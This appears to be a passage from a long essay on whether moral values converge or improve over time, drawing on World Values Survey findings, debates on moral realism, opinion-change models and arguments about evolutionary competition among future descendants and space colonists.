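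These experiments show that accident can decide which opinions spread, but they leave out much of what happens over centuries. Nobody's income, marriage or survival depended on a song, and each person chose once. In real societies people live with the results of a norm, and every generation can compare it with alternatives, so the better norm has more chances to win. But courts, schools and priests can also make it far harder to depart from the majority than it was on a website. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be stronger in real markets than in theirs. The laboratory results are therefore most useful for norms whose merits are hard to see or nearly equal. A farming village that copied its neighbours' bad irrigation would find out at the next harvest, but it might never have a reason to change funeral rites it had copied.

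### Are national values converging?

Modernisation theorists once expected trade, industry and mass media to make other countries' values more like those of Western democracies. Jackson and Medvedev (2024) tested this in *Worldwide divergence of values*, using answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries to repeated waves of the World Values Survey from 1981 to 2022. For each of 40 questions, they scaled the answers from 0 to 1, averaged them by country and measured whether the country averages moved apart over time.

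Differences between countries tended to grow on 27 of the 40 questions, and grew most on questions about personal freedom and obedience. They grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% on whether obedience is an important quality in children. When researchers first surveyed Australia and Pakistan, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis thought obedience was important. In the latest surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did.

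More countries joined the survey over time, which could have created a false impression of divergence. Jackson and Medvedev therefore repeated the analysis with 33 countries that had data for all three decades. Those countries' values were further apart in the 2000s and 2010s than in the 1990s, but did not move significantly further apart between the 2000s and the 2010s, so the divergence seems to have slowed.

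A gap in values between two countries can widen before it closes. This would happen if support for divorce followed the same S-shaped path in both countries but started 40 years later in one.

| Year | Support in the earlier country | Support in the later country | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 9 points |
| 40 | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| 80 | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| 120 | 99% | 90% | 9 points |

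A survey of the first 40 years would show sharp divergence, and one of the next 40 would show a plateau, although the two countries end up in nearly the same place. Some real data fit this picture. Between about 2000 and 2020, acceptance of homosexuality rose in both Canada (from 0.49 to 0.74) and Hong Kong (from 0.29 to 0.44), but the gap between them grew by half. According to *Cultures and Persons*, an earlier analysis by the political scientist Christian Welzel found that "emancipative" values, which stress personal freedom over obedience, were rising in almost all the nations he sampled, and fastest in knowledge economies. Welzel extrapolated some of the earlier figures from later trends, so his evidence is weaker for countries that joined the survey late.

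Delay does not explain all of the divergence, because Pakistanis came to value obedience in children more while Australians came to value it less. A theory in which wealth alone sets the pace would also not predict the growing gap between the values of Hong Kong and Canada, which had similar incomes throughout. Jackson and Medvedev's continental averages for the seven most divergent values moved steadily towards personal freedom in Europe, Oceania and the Americas, but hardly moved in Asia and Africa.

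Values became more alike within regions. The correlation between how close countries are to each other and how similar their values are rose from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the seventh. Similar wealth remained the best predictor of similar values, with a correlation of 0.59 in the seventh wave. This gives some support to Morris, since rich countries tend to resemble one another. It also gives some support to historians who stress inherited traditions, since wealth is associated with different changes in values in different places.

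Forty years is less than two generations, and these were unusual decades that included the end of the Cold War. Jackson and Medvedev warn that their results may apply only to this period and to the 40 questions. The World Values Survey scheduled its eighth wave for 2024 to 2026, which should help show whether the plateau is turning into convergence.

### Different answers at different levels

The evidence for necessity mostly concerns how people get food and organise themselves in large numbers, while the evidence for accident mostly concerns their moral and political opinions. Comparing M and d suggests why the two might differ. A society that rejected farming or officials usually had fewer people and less military strength as a result, however firmly its members agreed, so d was large in a region full of rivals. Two societies that differed only in whom they allowed to marry, or which animals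 they refused to eat, might have been equally strong, and with d close to zero, a small early majority could settle the matter for centuries.

Slavery and the position of women fall somewhere between, because they affect what a society can produce as well as what its members think is right. Morris may be correct that industry gives an advantage to societies that educate women and let workers change jobs. The size of that advantage is unknown, and so is whether it would have ended slavery without campaigners. The evidence doesn't justify confidence either that these changes had to happen or that they could easily have been avoided.

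The answer also depends on the timescale. If a norm had an advantage of one part in a thousand per generation, its odds would rise by only about 22% in 5,000 years, so it would look like an accident in any historical record. Over the much longer periods considered earlier, the same advantage could still make it nearly universal. Neither the historical record nor the experiments can rule out advantages that small. They can show that moral norms depend on accident over hundreds of years, and perhaps over thousands, but if a civilisation lasts far longer, its norms might still converge.

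## Do values improve when they are left free to change?

If norms converge over a very long future, it matters whether they converge on good ones. Optimists can point to the last few centuries, when slavery became illegal everywhere, women gained the vote in most countries and many governments gave up torture. Michael Huemer (2016) argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that this happened because people gradually came to recognise moral truths. If he is right, a society that avoids lock-in and keeps debating its values should end up with better ones than it has now.

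### The liberal trend as evidence of moral truth

Huemer is a moral realist, so he thinks some things are right or wrong whatever anyone believes. He uses "liberalism" to mean treating people as moral equals, respecting the dignity of the individual and opposing gratuitous violence and coercion. He cites Europe's murder rate, which fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. He also cites the end of slavery and of most colonial empires, and the spread of democracy, which no country had by modern standards in 1800 and about half have now.

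He thinks the rival explanations fail. Genes change too slowly, and racists in 1960s America did not suddenly start having fewer children. Industry might explain the end of slavery, but then it would be a coincidence that votes for women, distaste for war and opposition to torture spread in the same period. Random changes would be unlikely to move so many attitudes in one direction, in so many countries, for so long.

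Huemer's own explanation is that values improve in small steps. Most people absorb their culture's errors, but a few are slightly less biased and notice some of them. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Once people had accepted his position, later reformers could argue for tolerating atheists too. Huemer thinks reformers tend to win because they reason better than their opponents and are more likely to be writers, professors or leaders. If he is right, values that are free to change would tend to move towards the correct ones.

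The weakest part of this account is its claim that the least biased people usually have the most power to persuade, because it isn't clear why they should. Huemer himself observes that the aristocrats of the past, who were rich and secure, were usually the oppressors, and he quotes Aristotle's defence of war as a way of getting slaves. Clever and influential people can use their talents to defend an order that benefits them.

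### Explanations that need no moral truth

A debunking explanation accounts for a moral belief without assuming that the belief is true. In 2016 the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell gave an account that can be used this way. They think people evolved to care mainly about their own group when outsiders might bring disease, violence or competition for food, and to widen their moral concern when life is safe and outsiders are useful trading partners. If they are right, moral concern widened over the last two centuries in response to wealth and security.

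Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, accepts part of this but points out that it can't explain the treatment of women. Men oppressed women because women had less power, not because men saw them as dangerous, disease-carrying outsiders. Cofnas thinks self-interest explains much of the liberal trend, since most people in a hierarchy dislike being bullied and resist when they can. When they succeed, they inspire others. For example, French revolutionaries declared the rights of man in 1789, and two years later Olympe de Gouges published a declaration of the rights of woman.

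On his account, stronger states prevent more violence, and people who rarely see violence become more sensitive to it and sympathise more easily with others. Murder can also fall without any change in values. The American murder rate has halved since the 1990s, and nobody thinks that Americans disapproved of murder less then. Similarly, a Yanomamö warrior in the Amazon told an anthropologist that his people were tired of killing but could not trust their enemies to stop.

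Cofnas also disputes Huemer's starting point. The nomadic foragers whom anthropologists have studied could be merciless to outsiders, but within the group they shared and resisted domination, which made them more liberal there than most early farming states. If early foragers lived the same way, equality within societies declined for thousands of years before it recovered. No dictator had locked in people's values during that decline. Competition between groups favoured hierarchy, and values changed for the worse by liberal standards.

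Realists have two main replies. The first is that sympathy is one way people perceive moral truth. Cofnas answers that sympathy evolved because it helped animals raise their young and exchange favours, so its connection with moral truth would need a separate explanation. The second reply is that morality consists of the rules that serve everyone's interests, so people who pursue their own interests and have to bargain as equals might find the moral truth without looking for it. This reply seems stronger, but it gives little protection to anyone too weak to bargain.

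### What evidence could separate them?

The trend alone cannot settle the matter, because realists and anti-realists both predict it. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, argues that the historical record fits anti-realism better than Huemer's realism. Part of his explanation, as Cofnas summarises it, is that countries trade, communicate and conform to a shared global culture. If so, liberal laws, like abolition, did not spread through a series of independent discoveries.

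Looking at who benefits when values change would be more informative. If people mainly pursue their own interests, groups should win rights when they become able to organise, strike or vote. If people are recognising moral truths, concern should also reach those who can't do any of these things. Growing concern for animals is some evidence for the second explanation, although sympathy could also account for it. The treatment of foreigners is evidence against it. The United States spends less than 1% of its federal budget on foreign aid, yet in a 2017 survey 57% of likely voters thought this was too much and 6% thought it was too little.

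Another test would be what happens to values when conditions get worse. If rich societies became poor and frightened but kept arguing freely, Buchanan and Powell would expect these societies' moral concern to shrink. A realist could reply that fear biases people about morality, as it does about other subjects, so this result would not refute realism. But it would show that free discussion is not enough to protect liberal values, which matters more for predicting the far future than whether moral truths exist.

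### Which arguments win?

The researcher Pontus Strimling and his colleagues have tried to predict which moral opinions gain support. They assume that arguments about harm, fairness and liberty appeal to nearly everyone, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity appeal mainly to conservatives. An opinion has an "argument advantage" if arguments about harm, fairness and liberty support it better than they support the opposite opinion. They predict that opinions with a larger advantage spread faster.

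Researchers tested the theory in 2019 on 74 issues, using 44 years of American polls. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* reports that opinion on gay rights changed rapidly because supporters of same-sex marriage appeal to fairness and opponents to authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia has moved more slowly because both sides have strong arguments.

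In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) measure the advantage by showing participants a list of general arguments, such as that someone is being denied their rights. Participants tick the arguments that support their own opinion, then those that people on the other side would use. If 70% tick an argument for one side and 10% tick it for the other, it counts as +0.6 for the first side. An opinion's advantage is the average of these scores over all the arguments about harm, violence, fairness and liberty.

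A retrospective test of the method used polls up to 2010 to predict American opinion in 2018 on 63 questions. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 4.5 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for extending past trends and 6.7 for assuming no change. When the forecasts started from 2016, the method did no better than extending past trends. So the measure contains information about where opinion is going, but it improves forecasts only modestly over a simple trend line.

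*Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 33 questions in 94 societies. The argument scores came from a survey of 965 people in the United States and Greece, and the two countries' scores agreed almost perfectly. The correlation between an opinion's score and its global rate of change was 0.63, so the scores accounted for about 40% of the variation in those rates. Acceptance of homosexuality had one of the highest scores and grew fastest. The odds of acceptance multiplied by about 1.9 every ten years, which would raise support from 30% to 45% in that time.

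Some predictions failed. Equal rights for immigrants had a high argument score, but support for them seems to have fallen. Parents beating their children had a negative score, yet it became more accepted in the 35 countries with data. About half of the 33 questions concern sex, marriage, abortion or gender roles, and several are near-duplicates, so the study provides fewer independent tests than it seems to. The argument survey took place after most of the changes it was meant to explain, so some practices may have sounded fair because people had got used to them. Young and old participants gave similar scores, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

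### Reasoning or another kind of selection?

In the researchers' model, a share q of the population are liberals, whom only arguments about harm, fairness and liberty persuade, at least in the simplest case. The rest are conservatives, whom all kinds of argument persuade equally. Let l and c be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the favoured opinion, and m its share in the whole population. Let a be the size of the argument advantage, and k the chance that someone meets and accepts an argument in one round. Then

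change in l = k[a·m(1 − l) − (1 − a)(1 − q)(l − c)]

change in c = k·q(l − c).

Suppose half the population are liberals, both groups start at 50% support, a is 0.4 and k is 0.1. In the first round, support rises by one percentage point among liberals and stays the same among conservatives. Conservatives then begin to follow, because they now hear the favoured opinion slightly more often. Eventually everyone holds it, and the same would happen if it had started with only a few supporters. The model therefore has only one attractor, so the outcome is predetermined as long as the arguments and people's responses to them stay the same.

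If everyone is a liberal, the first equation becomes k·a·l(1 − l), which is almost the same as the earlier equation for a norm under cultural selection, with an advantage of k·a. So the process is a form of selection, in which opinions spread because people find the arguments for them persuasive. It isn't necessarily irrational, since scientific theories also spread because people find the evidence for them persuasive, and some of them are true.

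But the model would work equally well with the labels reversed. If some people responded only to arguments about purity and authority, while everyone else responded to all arguments, purity and authority would win in the same way. The direction of change depends on which arguments people are willing to listen to. Evidence that arguments change minds therefore supports the claim that discussion moves values, but showing that it improves them requires a separate argument that harm, fairness and liberty are what morality is about. Many people, including most liberals, believe this, but it is a moral judgement that the surveys can't confirm.

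*Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) provides direct evidence that people respond in this way. The study gave 375 people arguments on nine moral issues. In the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, Strimling says that arguments about care and fairness can move both liberals and conservatives, while conservative arguments mostly persuade people who are already conservative. He also told Nautilus that good arguments are not enough, because people have to be discussing the question as well. A government might therefore be able to stop the trend by keeping a subject out of conversation, without having to refute the arguments.

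### Competition for moral status

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI safety, is more pessimistic about how moral opinions change. In *Morality is Scary*, a 2021 post, he argues that philosophers and AI researchers tend to assume other people are as unsure of their values, and as willing to reason about them, as they are. He thinks this describes only a small minority. Drawing on Will Storr's book *The Status Game* (2021), he suggests that most people take their morality from their group and use it to gain status, by showing that they hold the group's values and sometimes by punishing people who don't.

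Such competition can push a norm much further than anyone wanted. Suppose the members of a sect give 10% of their income to the poor and most admire those who give a tenth more than average. If everyone then matches the admired members, the new average is 11%, and people have to give about 12% to stand out. After ten rounds the average is 26%, and after 24 it is nearly all of their income. The poor would benefit. But if the sect admired people for exposing heretics, the same process would produce more and more accusations, and anyone who objected would risk being accused too.

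A moral change sometimes brings its supporters status and is also right. British opponents of the slave trade gained a reputation for virtue, and they were right. So competition for status doesn't show that a reform was mistaken, but it removes a reason to expect reforms to be good on average. It could also weaken Huemer's mechanism, because a reformer who sees an error may lose status by pointing it out.

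Huemer could reply that status games don't push values in any particular direction, so they can't explain why so many societies became more liberal. This is a fair objection to status as a complete explanation, but status could still have spread liberal values from powerful countries to others that wanted their respect. It might spread different values if different countries became powerful. Dai worries that even AI systems that faithfully did what people wanted might not produce a good future, because people competing for status may not want to examine their values.

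### A good future as a narrow target

Even steady moral progress might stop far short of the best achievable future. In *Better Futures*, an essay series partly co-written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) assumes for illustration that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if it survives, its future will be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing all the risk to survival would then gain 2% of the best feasible value (20% of 10%). Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would gain 72% (80% of the missing 90%), or 36 times as much. These figures measure only the size of the problem. MacAskill admits that improving the quality of the future may be harder than improving the odds of survival, and he considers this the strongest argument against prioritizing quality.

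Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future near-best if it has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one, and mostly great if it has at least 50%. They compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to an uninhabited island. A crew might get there because the island is large, because the crew navigates well, or because only some of its members need to land. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that the island is large, meaning that a wide range of futures would be near-best. A society could be free, rich and peaceful and still make one enormous moral mistake, such as mistreating digital minds that have feelings.

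In one of their models, the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as how many beings exist, how well their lives go and whether society treats all of them justly. With ten factors, a society that scores 90% on each achieves 35% of the maximum value, and one that scores 100% on nine but 10% on the last achieves 10%.

This conclusion depends heavily on multiplying the factors. If value were the average of ten separate goods, a society that scored 100% on nine and 10% on the last would still achieve 91%. A moderately good civilisation might also come close to the maximum if extra resources added less and less value. Critics also object that a product of factors between zero and one can never be negative. A civilisation that spread vast suffering through space could be worse than an empty universe, and making it larger or more powerful would add to the harm.

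### Would people converge on it?

If a good future is a narrow target, people must aim at it. They would have to converge widely on the correct view and be motivated to act on it, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think is unlikely. If there are objective moral truths, they might be so strange that people who learned them wouldn't care. If there are none, people who begin with different feelings and ways of reasoning may have no reason to reach the same view, however long they think. A ruler might also avoid arguments that threatened his plans.

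Present agreement about values may also be misleading. Almost everyone favours health, safety and wealth, but these are useful for nearly any purpose. A monk, a gambler and a conservationist could all vote for a richer society and then want different things done with the wealth. Their disagreement would matter more as technology gave each of them more power to pursue what they wanted.

A published objection concerns people who want to do whatever is right but are unsure what that is. Standard theorems about rational agreement imply that if these people start with the same priors and share all their evidence, they will end up assigning the same probability to each moral theory. They would then favour similar futures. The argument doesn't apply to people with more specific aims, because someone who simply wants to help chickens and someone who simply wants to help cows can agree about all the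 facts and still disagree about what to do. Different cultures may also give people different priors about morality, in which case the theorems don't apply.

Other critics appeal to deliberate reflection. If society set aside a long period to study moral questions before using most of its resources, it would not matter that ordinary cultural change goes wrong. And if people agreed to use only a third of those resources as the process recommended, that third might still produce close to the best results. This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that everyone must converge. But it would not leave values to improve on their own, since somebody has to design the process, protect it from competition for status and persuade others to follow its conclusions. It also depends on reflection being a reliable way to find moral truth, which MacAskill largely takes for granted. His own goal is "viatopia",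 a society that can guide itself towards near-best outcomes because existential risk is low, many moral views can flourish and people make major decisions thoughtfully.

### Trade between value systems

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about futures in which only some people aim at the good, because groups with different values can trade. Suppose one group owns 10% of the resources in every galaxy and wants as many happy lives as possible, wherever they are. Everyone else cares only about what happens in our galaxy. The first group can trade its share of our galaxy for everyone else's shares of the other galaxies, and so get nearly everything it wants. If its values are correct, the future is near-best even though people with other values started with 90% of the resources.

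Trade helps much less if the majority wants to fill every galaxy with temples to its god. The first group then has nothing to offer that the majority values more than what the majority would have to give up, and the future stays at about 10% of its potential. The two groups might compromise on temples full of happy worshippers, but only if the majority would accept such temples.

Threats are another problem. Someone who knows that a group hates suffering could threaten to create suffering unless the group hands over resources. Giving in leaves less for good purposes and encourages more threats, but if the group refuses, the threatener may carry out the threat. Trade also needs enforceable agreements, and a ruler who already controls everything has little reason to bargain. Most importantly, even perfectly fair trade can spread good values only if some people with resources still hold them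 when bargaining begins. Competition or fashion may have eliminated those values by then.

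## What would unchecked competition select for in the long run?

Competition can eliminate good values even while wealth, knowledge and intelligence keep growing. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution's past record gives us good reason to trust where it will take us. The record is impressive. Life began as simple replicators and has produced conscious animals, language and science, and people now live much longer and work more productively than they did a few centuries ago.

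Bostrom thinks this proves little. Suppose life dies out on 999 of every 1,000 planets where it begins, before anyone evolves who could wonder about it. Anyone who does wonder must live on one of the remaining planets, and will look back on a long rise from microbes to minds. We would therefore see such a history whether progress was nearly inevitable or very unlikely. Even if it was nearly inevitable, the conditions that produced it may not last. Bostrom argues that we don't know whether evolution will go wrong, and describes two ways in which it could.

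### Outsourced minds and endless work

Bostrom's first scenario involves uploads, computer emulations of particular human brains. Engineers learn to separate a mind's abilities into modules. An upload can then hire an arithmetic module instead of maintaining its own arithmetic skills, and it can hire others to put its thoughts into words or manage its personal life. Uploads that insist on doing everything themselves may enjoy it, but they work less efficiently and lose ground to those that hire modules.

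Eventually there may be no complete minds left, only modules trading with one another. Bostrom fears that none of these modules would be conscious, and that a network of them would have no more feelings of its own than a corporation does. Such a society could be far richer than ours, but nobody would be there to benefit. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans, since a conscious machine's welfare would matter too.

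The scenario assumes that modules work well with others that developed separately. But a language module may work properly only with the reasoning module it developed alongside. If so, the most efficient unit might be something like a whole human mind. Bostrom sees no strong reason to expect this, because human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons.

In his second scenario, workers stay conscious but lose most of what makes life worth living. People joke, dance, fall in love and play games because these inclinations helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In a different economy, the fittest worker might be one who does dull, repetitive work without stopping, to raise output by a tiny amount.

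Life today is much better than this for many people, but Bostrom thinks that is because our desires have not adapted to modern conditions. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate constantly to sperm banks, and hardly anyone does. Average income has risen because the economy has grown faster than the population. Uploads could reverse this by copying themselves almost instantly. If their number doubled every week while the economy doubled every two weeks, average income would halve every two weeks and fall about a thousandfold in 20 weeks. Bostrom expects that, without social limits on copying, income would fall until uploads could no longer afford to copy themselves often.

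Art and play might survive as signals of qualities that are hard to check directly. Only a healthy peacock can bear the handicap of a large tail, so peahens can use the tail to judge his health. People may tell jokes or write poems partly for similar reasons. Bostrom doubts that we can rely on this, for several reasons. Uploads would not need to attract mates, and an auditor might be able to inspect a mind directly, much as a bank today checks a customer's statements rather than his watch. Some displays are also worthless in themselves, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying their own wealth.

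Bostrom uses "eudaemonic agents" for beings that are conscious and keep such interests. Competitors could drive them to extinction by taking all their resources. Or eudaemonic agents could survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the world's population and wealth shrank towards zero. For example, they might keep one pleasant solar system forever while their rivals took the rest of the galaxy. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the other stars could have supported good lives. Someone who mainly wants good lives to continue might accept it, but someone who wants as many as possible would consider it an almost total loss.

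A free market may not protect eudaemonic agents, even though people who value art and leisure can pay for them. Property rights are only as strong as their enforcement, and much more powerful rivals could rob eudaemonic agents or rewrite the laws. The agents' own children might also come to want other things. And if a million people want eudaemonic lives to exist in the distant future, each may leave the others to pay for it. Bostrom concludes that if evolution is heading towards one of his scenarios, only a singleton could prevent it.

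He is less sure that eudaemonic agents would lose an open war. The two sides would probably not divide neatly by values, so some eudaemonic agents would end up in the winning alliance. If its members could bind themselves permanently, those agents might be safe from then on.

### Descendants who want descendants

Hanson's *On Evolved Values* (2021) makes the more specific prediction that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will directly value having more descendants and know that they do. Selection favours creatures that behave as if they wanted many descendants, but so far it has given people a jumble of desires that once had roughly the same effect. The jumble can fail when conditions change, as when contraception lets couples have sex without having children. Someone who simply wanted more descendants would notice the problem and adjust, and so would tend to leave more of them.

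He thinks this applies to artificial descendants as well as biological ones, and under any institutions that leave enough room for selection. If mobs punish anyone who breaks their norms, selection favours people who please mobs. If a democratic world government decides who may reproduce, selection favours people who can influence that government. These people would please the mob or influence the government in order to have more descendants.

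Altruism would become rarer if it reduced how many descendants altruists had. Suppose an engineer spends years building a bridge for her town and has one child instead of three. Everyone can use the bridge, but fewer people in the next generation will have learned or inherited her public spirit. Hanson asks whether civilisation is better off with more such acts today and fewer in the future. His argument is weaker where people learn public spirit from those they admire, because the bridge might inspire many people to imitate her.

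Selection acts on capability as well as on the desire for descendants. A devoted but incompetent parent might raise two healthy children while a less devoted but capable one raises three, so capability could spread first even if devotion declined. Hanson is therefore predicting what would happen after selection had already made most people capable. He adds that there may be many equilibria, including some in which maximising reproduction also serves other values, but he suspects these would be hard to maintain for long.

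Hanson partly changed his mind in *More On Evolved Values*, where he compares the conscious mind to a press secretary. Part of a future mind might still aim at long-run evolutionary success, but the values that mind declared would be meant to make a good impression and show which allies it supported. Few people would want to join a coalition whose leader announced that she cared only about her descendants. Coalitions would also need different values to distinguish themselves from each other. He therefore expects declared values to stay closer to present human ones than he first thought, especially if others cannot easily monitor what people do.

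This revision matters more for what people would think and say than for what they would do. A future judge might sincerely believe in fairness and still find reasons to rule for whoever could help her descendants.

### The race to settle space

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models what competition would do to a civilisation spreading through space. Colonists travel between "oases", such as stars, separated by nearly empty space. They send out "seeds", each of which settles an oasis, builds an economy there and eventually launches more seeds. Hanson assumes that technology has stopped improving and that nobody can enforce property rights in unsettled oases, so each one belongs to whoever gets there first.

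Let N be the number of seeds that a colony launches, and A the number it must launch for one to survive the journey on average. While there are still plenty of empty oases ahead, the number of successful new colonies per old one is

G = N / A.

If each generation covers a distance x and takes a time T, the frontier advances at a speed of x/T. Waiting longer before launching lets a colony build more seeds, but it also increases T. Flying further in one journey increases x, but more seeds fail on the way. The colonists at the front are those with the highest x/T among those whose G is at least 1.

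In equilibrium, each colony at the front produces an average of exactly one successful successor (G = 1). If each produced two, some colonists could leave a little earlier, accept heavier losses and still pull ahead of everyone else. So if a colony at the front launches a million seeds, on average all but one will fail.

Even small luxuries would put a group at a disadvantage in such a race. Suppose each generation covers 10 light-years in 100 years, but one group spends an extra year at every stop building monuments. After a million years, the monument builders would be about 990 light-years, or 99 stops, behind the leaders, and the best stars ahead of them would already be occupied. After enough generations, almost everyone at the frontier would be descended from people who devoted almost no time or resources to goals other than expansion.

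Most settled stars, however, would be far behind the frontier. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a later account for general readers, Hanson (2008) points out that colonists could leave a few people at each star with almost no loss of speed. Invading a developed star system would not be worthwhile, so those few people and their descendants could hold it for a very long time. The race would select only weakly among their values, which might depend on arbitrary quirks of the people who stayed. If the race had used up most of the resources, they would inherit much poorer systems. In the 1998 paper, Hanson had expected very few colonists to remain, and those few to be in a hurry to catch up.

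Hanson claims only that there is at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now. One reason for doubt is that competition needs many generations to select strongly for one strategy. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's short journeys with long-range settlement, in which civilisation spreads in only a few generations. If one strategy has a 1% advantage per generation, its odds grow by only about 10% in ten generations, but by a factor of about 21,000 in a thousand.

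### Can patient altruists keep up?

In 2012 Carl Shulman argued that good values don't have to be a handicap in a space race, and Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, generalised the argument in 2013. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has the same reason to survive and gather resources as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. If both plan far enough ahead, they will behave alike until the competition is over, and only then will the altruist start using her resources to make people happy.

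Shulman imagines Eudaimonians, who want to create rich and happy lives, racing against Locusts, who want only to expand. A probe that could settle a star would already have to carry a vast amount of information. An instruction to create happy lives later would add almost nothing, and might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, much less than the distance between neighbouring stars. This handicap would be decisive in an infinite race, but the race must end because the universe is expanding and only galaxies within a few billion light-years are reachable.

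Christiano also explains why competition has so far seemed to favour selfishness. Animals don't plan centuries ahead, so a creature that enjoys helping others will help them now instead of first gathering resources. People cannot make their children share their values, so a family's fortune soon passes to heirs who want something else. If future agents could plan well and pass on their values exactly, selection would favour patient agents, whatever their goals.

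Suppose altruists own 10% of the world's wealth, other people own the rest, and everyone earns a 5% return each year. If each group saves a fixed share of its income, then

odds after t years = starting odds × [(1 + altruists' growth) / (1 + others' growth)]ᵗ,

where the odds are the altruists' wealth divided by everyone else's.

| What the groups do | Altruists' growth | Others' growth | Altruists' share after 500 years | Altruists' share after 1,000 years |
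|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists save 60% of income, others save 80% | 3% | 4% | 0.09% | 0.0007% |
| Both save 80% | 4% | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Altruists save everything, others save 80% | 5% | 4% | 93% | 99.9% |
| Both save everything, but altruists earn one-fiftieth less | 4.9% | 5% | 6.5% | 4.1% |

No economy could grow this fast for a thousand years, since even 4% a year would multiply its wealth by about 10¹⁷. But the comparison shows that the argument works only if altruists are more patient than their rivals. Altruists who give generously today almost disappear, and those who are only as patient as their rivals just keep the share they started with. If good values reduced their returns even slightly, equally patient altruists would eventually lose most of their share. In the last case they would have about 0.09% after 5,000 years.

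Good values could put altruists at a competitive disadvantage in several ways. Altruists might refuse to lie, exploit their workers or risk a war, and they might spend resources protecting vulnerable people. They might also stop to consider whether a strategy was cruel while their rivals went ahead with it. In space, a group that valued expansion for its own sake could burn a whole galaxy's resources to reach the next one slightly sooner. Shulman expects Eudaimonians to burn resources too, when they gain more than they use up. But they would stop once there was little left to gain, while pure expansionists might not.

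Agreements can solve some of these problems. Two groups that both want to use their galaxies for something would gain from a treaty against burning them, but a group that simply likes expanding has no reason to sign one.

Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, accepts that competition might not eliminate altruism but expects altruism to remain a minority value. Much present altruism comes from emotions that happen to have survived, and competition could weed those out. The remaining altruists would face corporations and states that also plan strategically, and he doubts that caring about events a million years away would help anyone displace these institutions. For example, if influence over AI proved decisive, rich egoists would invest in it too. Selfish people could also become as patient as altruists if they expected to live for billions of years.

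Tomasik distrusts theoretical arguments for dramatic change because it is often easy to argue just as convincingly for the opposite conclusion. His starting guess is that the powerful will have roughly the same mix of selfish and altruistic motives as today, although their particular values may be very different. This seems sensible for the next few centuries, but it is less useful over millions of years, because small differences that last can matter a great deal, as the table shows.

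### What the predictions depend on

All these arguments depend on values being heritable, meaning that those who gain resources pass them to successors who want roughly the same things. Strategic agents have good reason to preserve their goals, but Tomasik argues in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* that this seems very hard in complex or chaotic systems. Failure to preserve goals would hurt patient altruists most. Suppose that 1% of their resources pass each century to heirs who don't share their values, while 0.1% of everyone else's resources pass to new altruists. Even if good values were no competitive disadvantage, the altruists' share would move towards about 9% (0.1 / 1.1), whatever its starting size.

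The race for space is less vulnerable to such changes. Whenever a few colonists became more devoted to expansion, they would tend to move ahead of the less devoted and multiply. Competition can therefore keep recreating expansionist values from occasional chance changes, but it does the same for kindness only if kindness also helps people win.

Competition must also last long enough for selection to act. Assadi thinks the comfort and freedom of the modern world may be a temporary interruption. If people can extract only so much wealth from a fixed stock of resources, income per head must eventually stop growing, and population growth could then bring people back to subsistence. Technology also now changes so quickly that an institution suited to one set of conditions has little time to spread before they change. If technology stopped improving, selection would have much longer to act. But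 competition might end before then if agents could make binding agreements or defend themselves with few resources.

How long competition would take to eliminate good values depends on how much they disadvantage those who hold them. Bostrom's outsourcers might win quickly, because uploads could copy themselves in moments and the efficiency gains could be large. Shulman's Eudaimonians give up so little competitiveness for their values that billions of years might not be enough to eliminate them. If good values carried no disadvantage, competition would never select against them, though they could still disappear by chance. If happy minds worked better, competition would favour happiness.

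I find the case for patient altruists a convincing reply to the claim that competition must eliminate good values. It doesn't show that good values will prevail, since altruists start with a small share, may be no more patient than anyone else, and have to keep their values intact until the competition ends. Similarly, Hanson's and Bostrom's arguments show that competition could eliminate good values, but not how much of a competitive disadvantage those values will be in practice.

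### How good would such a future be?

Being fit does not make a way of life good. As Bostrom says, if a plague killed every mammal, it would have proved fitter, but its victory would not be good. Assadi leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be good or bad. He suggests that digital minds might evolve to work harder because they enjoyed their work, or because they feared doing it badly. Both kinds of mind might be equally productive but have very different lives.

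Some good things are useful to competitors. Spacecraft need builders who understand physics, and groups whose members trust one another waste less effort on guards and lawyers. Consciousness might also survive, if any mind that can model itself and the world must be conscious. Nobody knows whether such minds must be conscious, and the value of Bostrom's outsourced society depends heavily on the answer.

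But competition would preserve these things only as far as they were useful. Suppose workers produce most when they have two hours of leisure a day, because with less they make mistakes and with more they lose working time. Even if they would like eight hours, competition would leave them only two. Similarly, Tomasik expects cooperation to persist among powerful agents, who have something to offer one another, but he is unsure whether compassion for animals or other powerless beings would survive.

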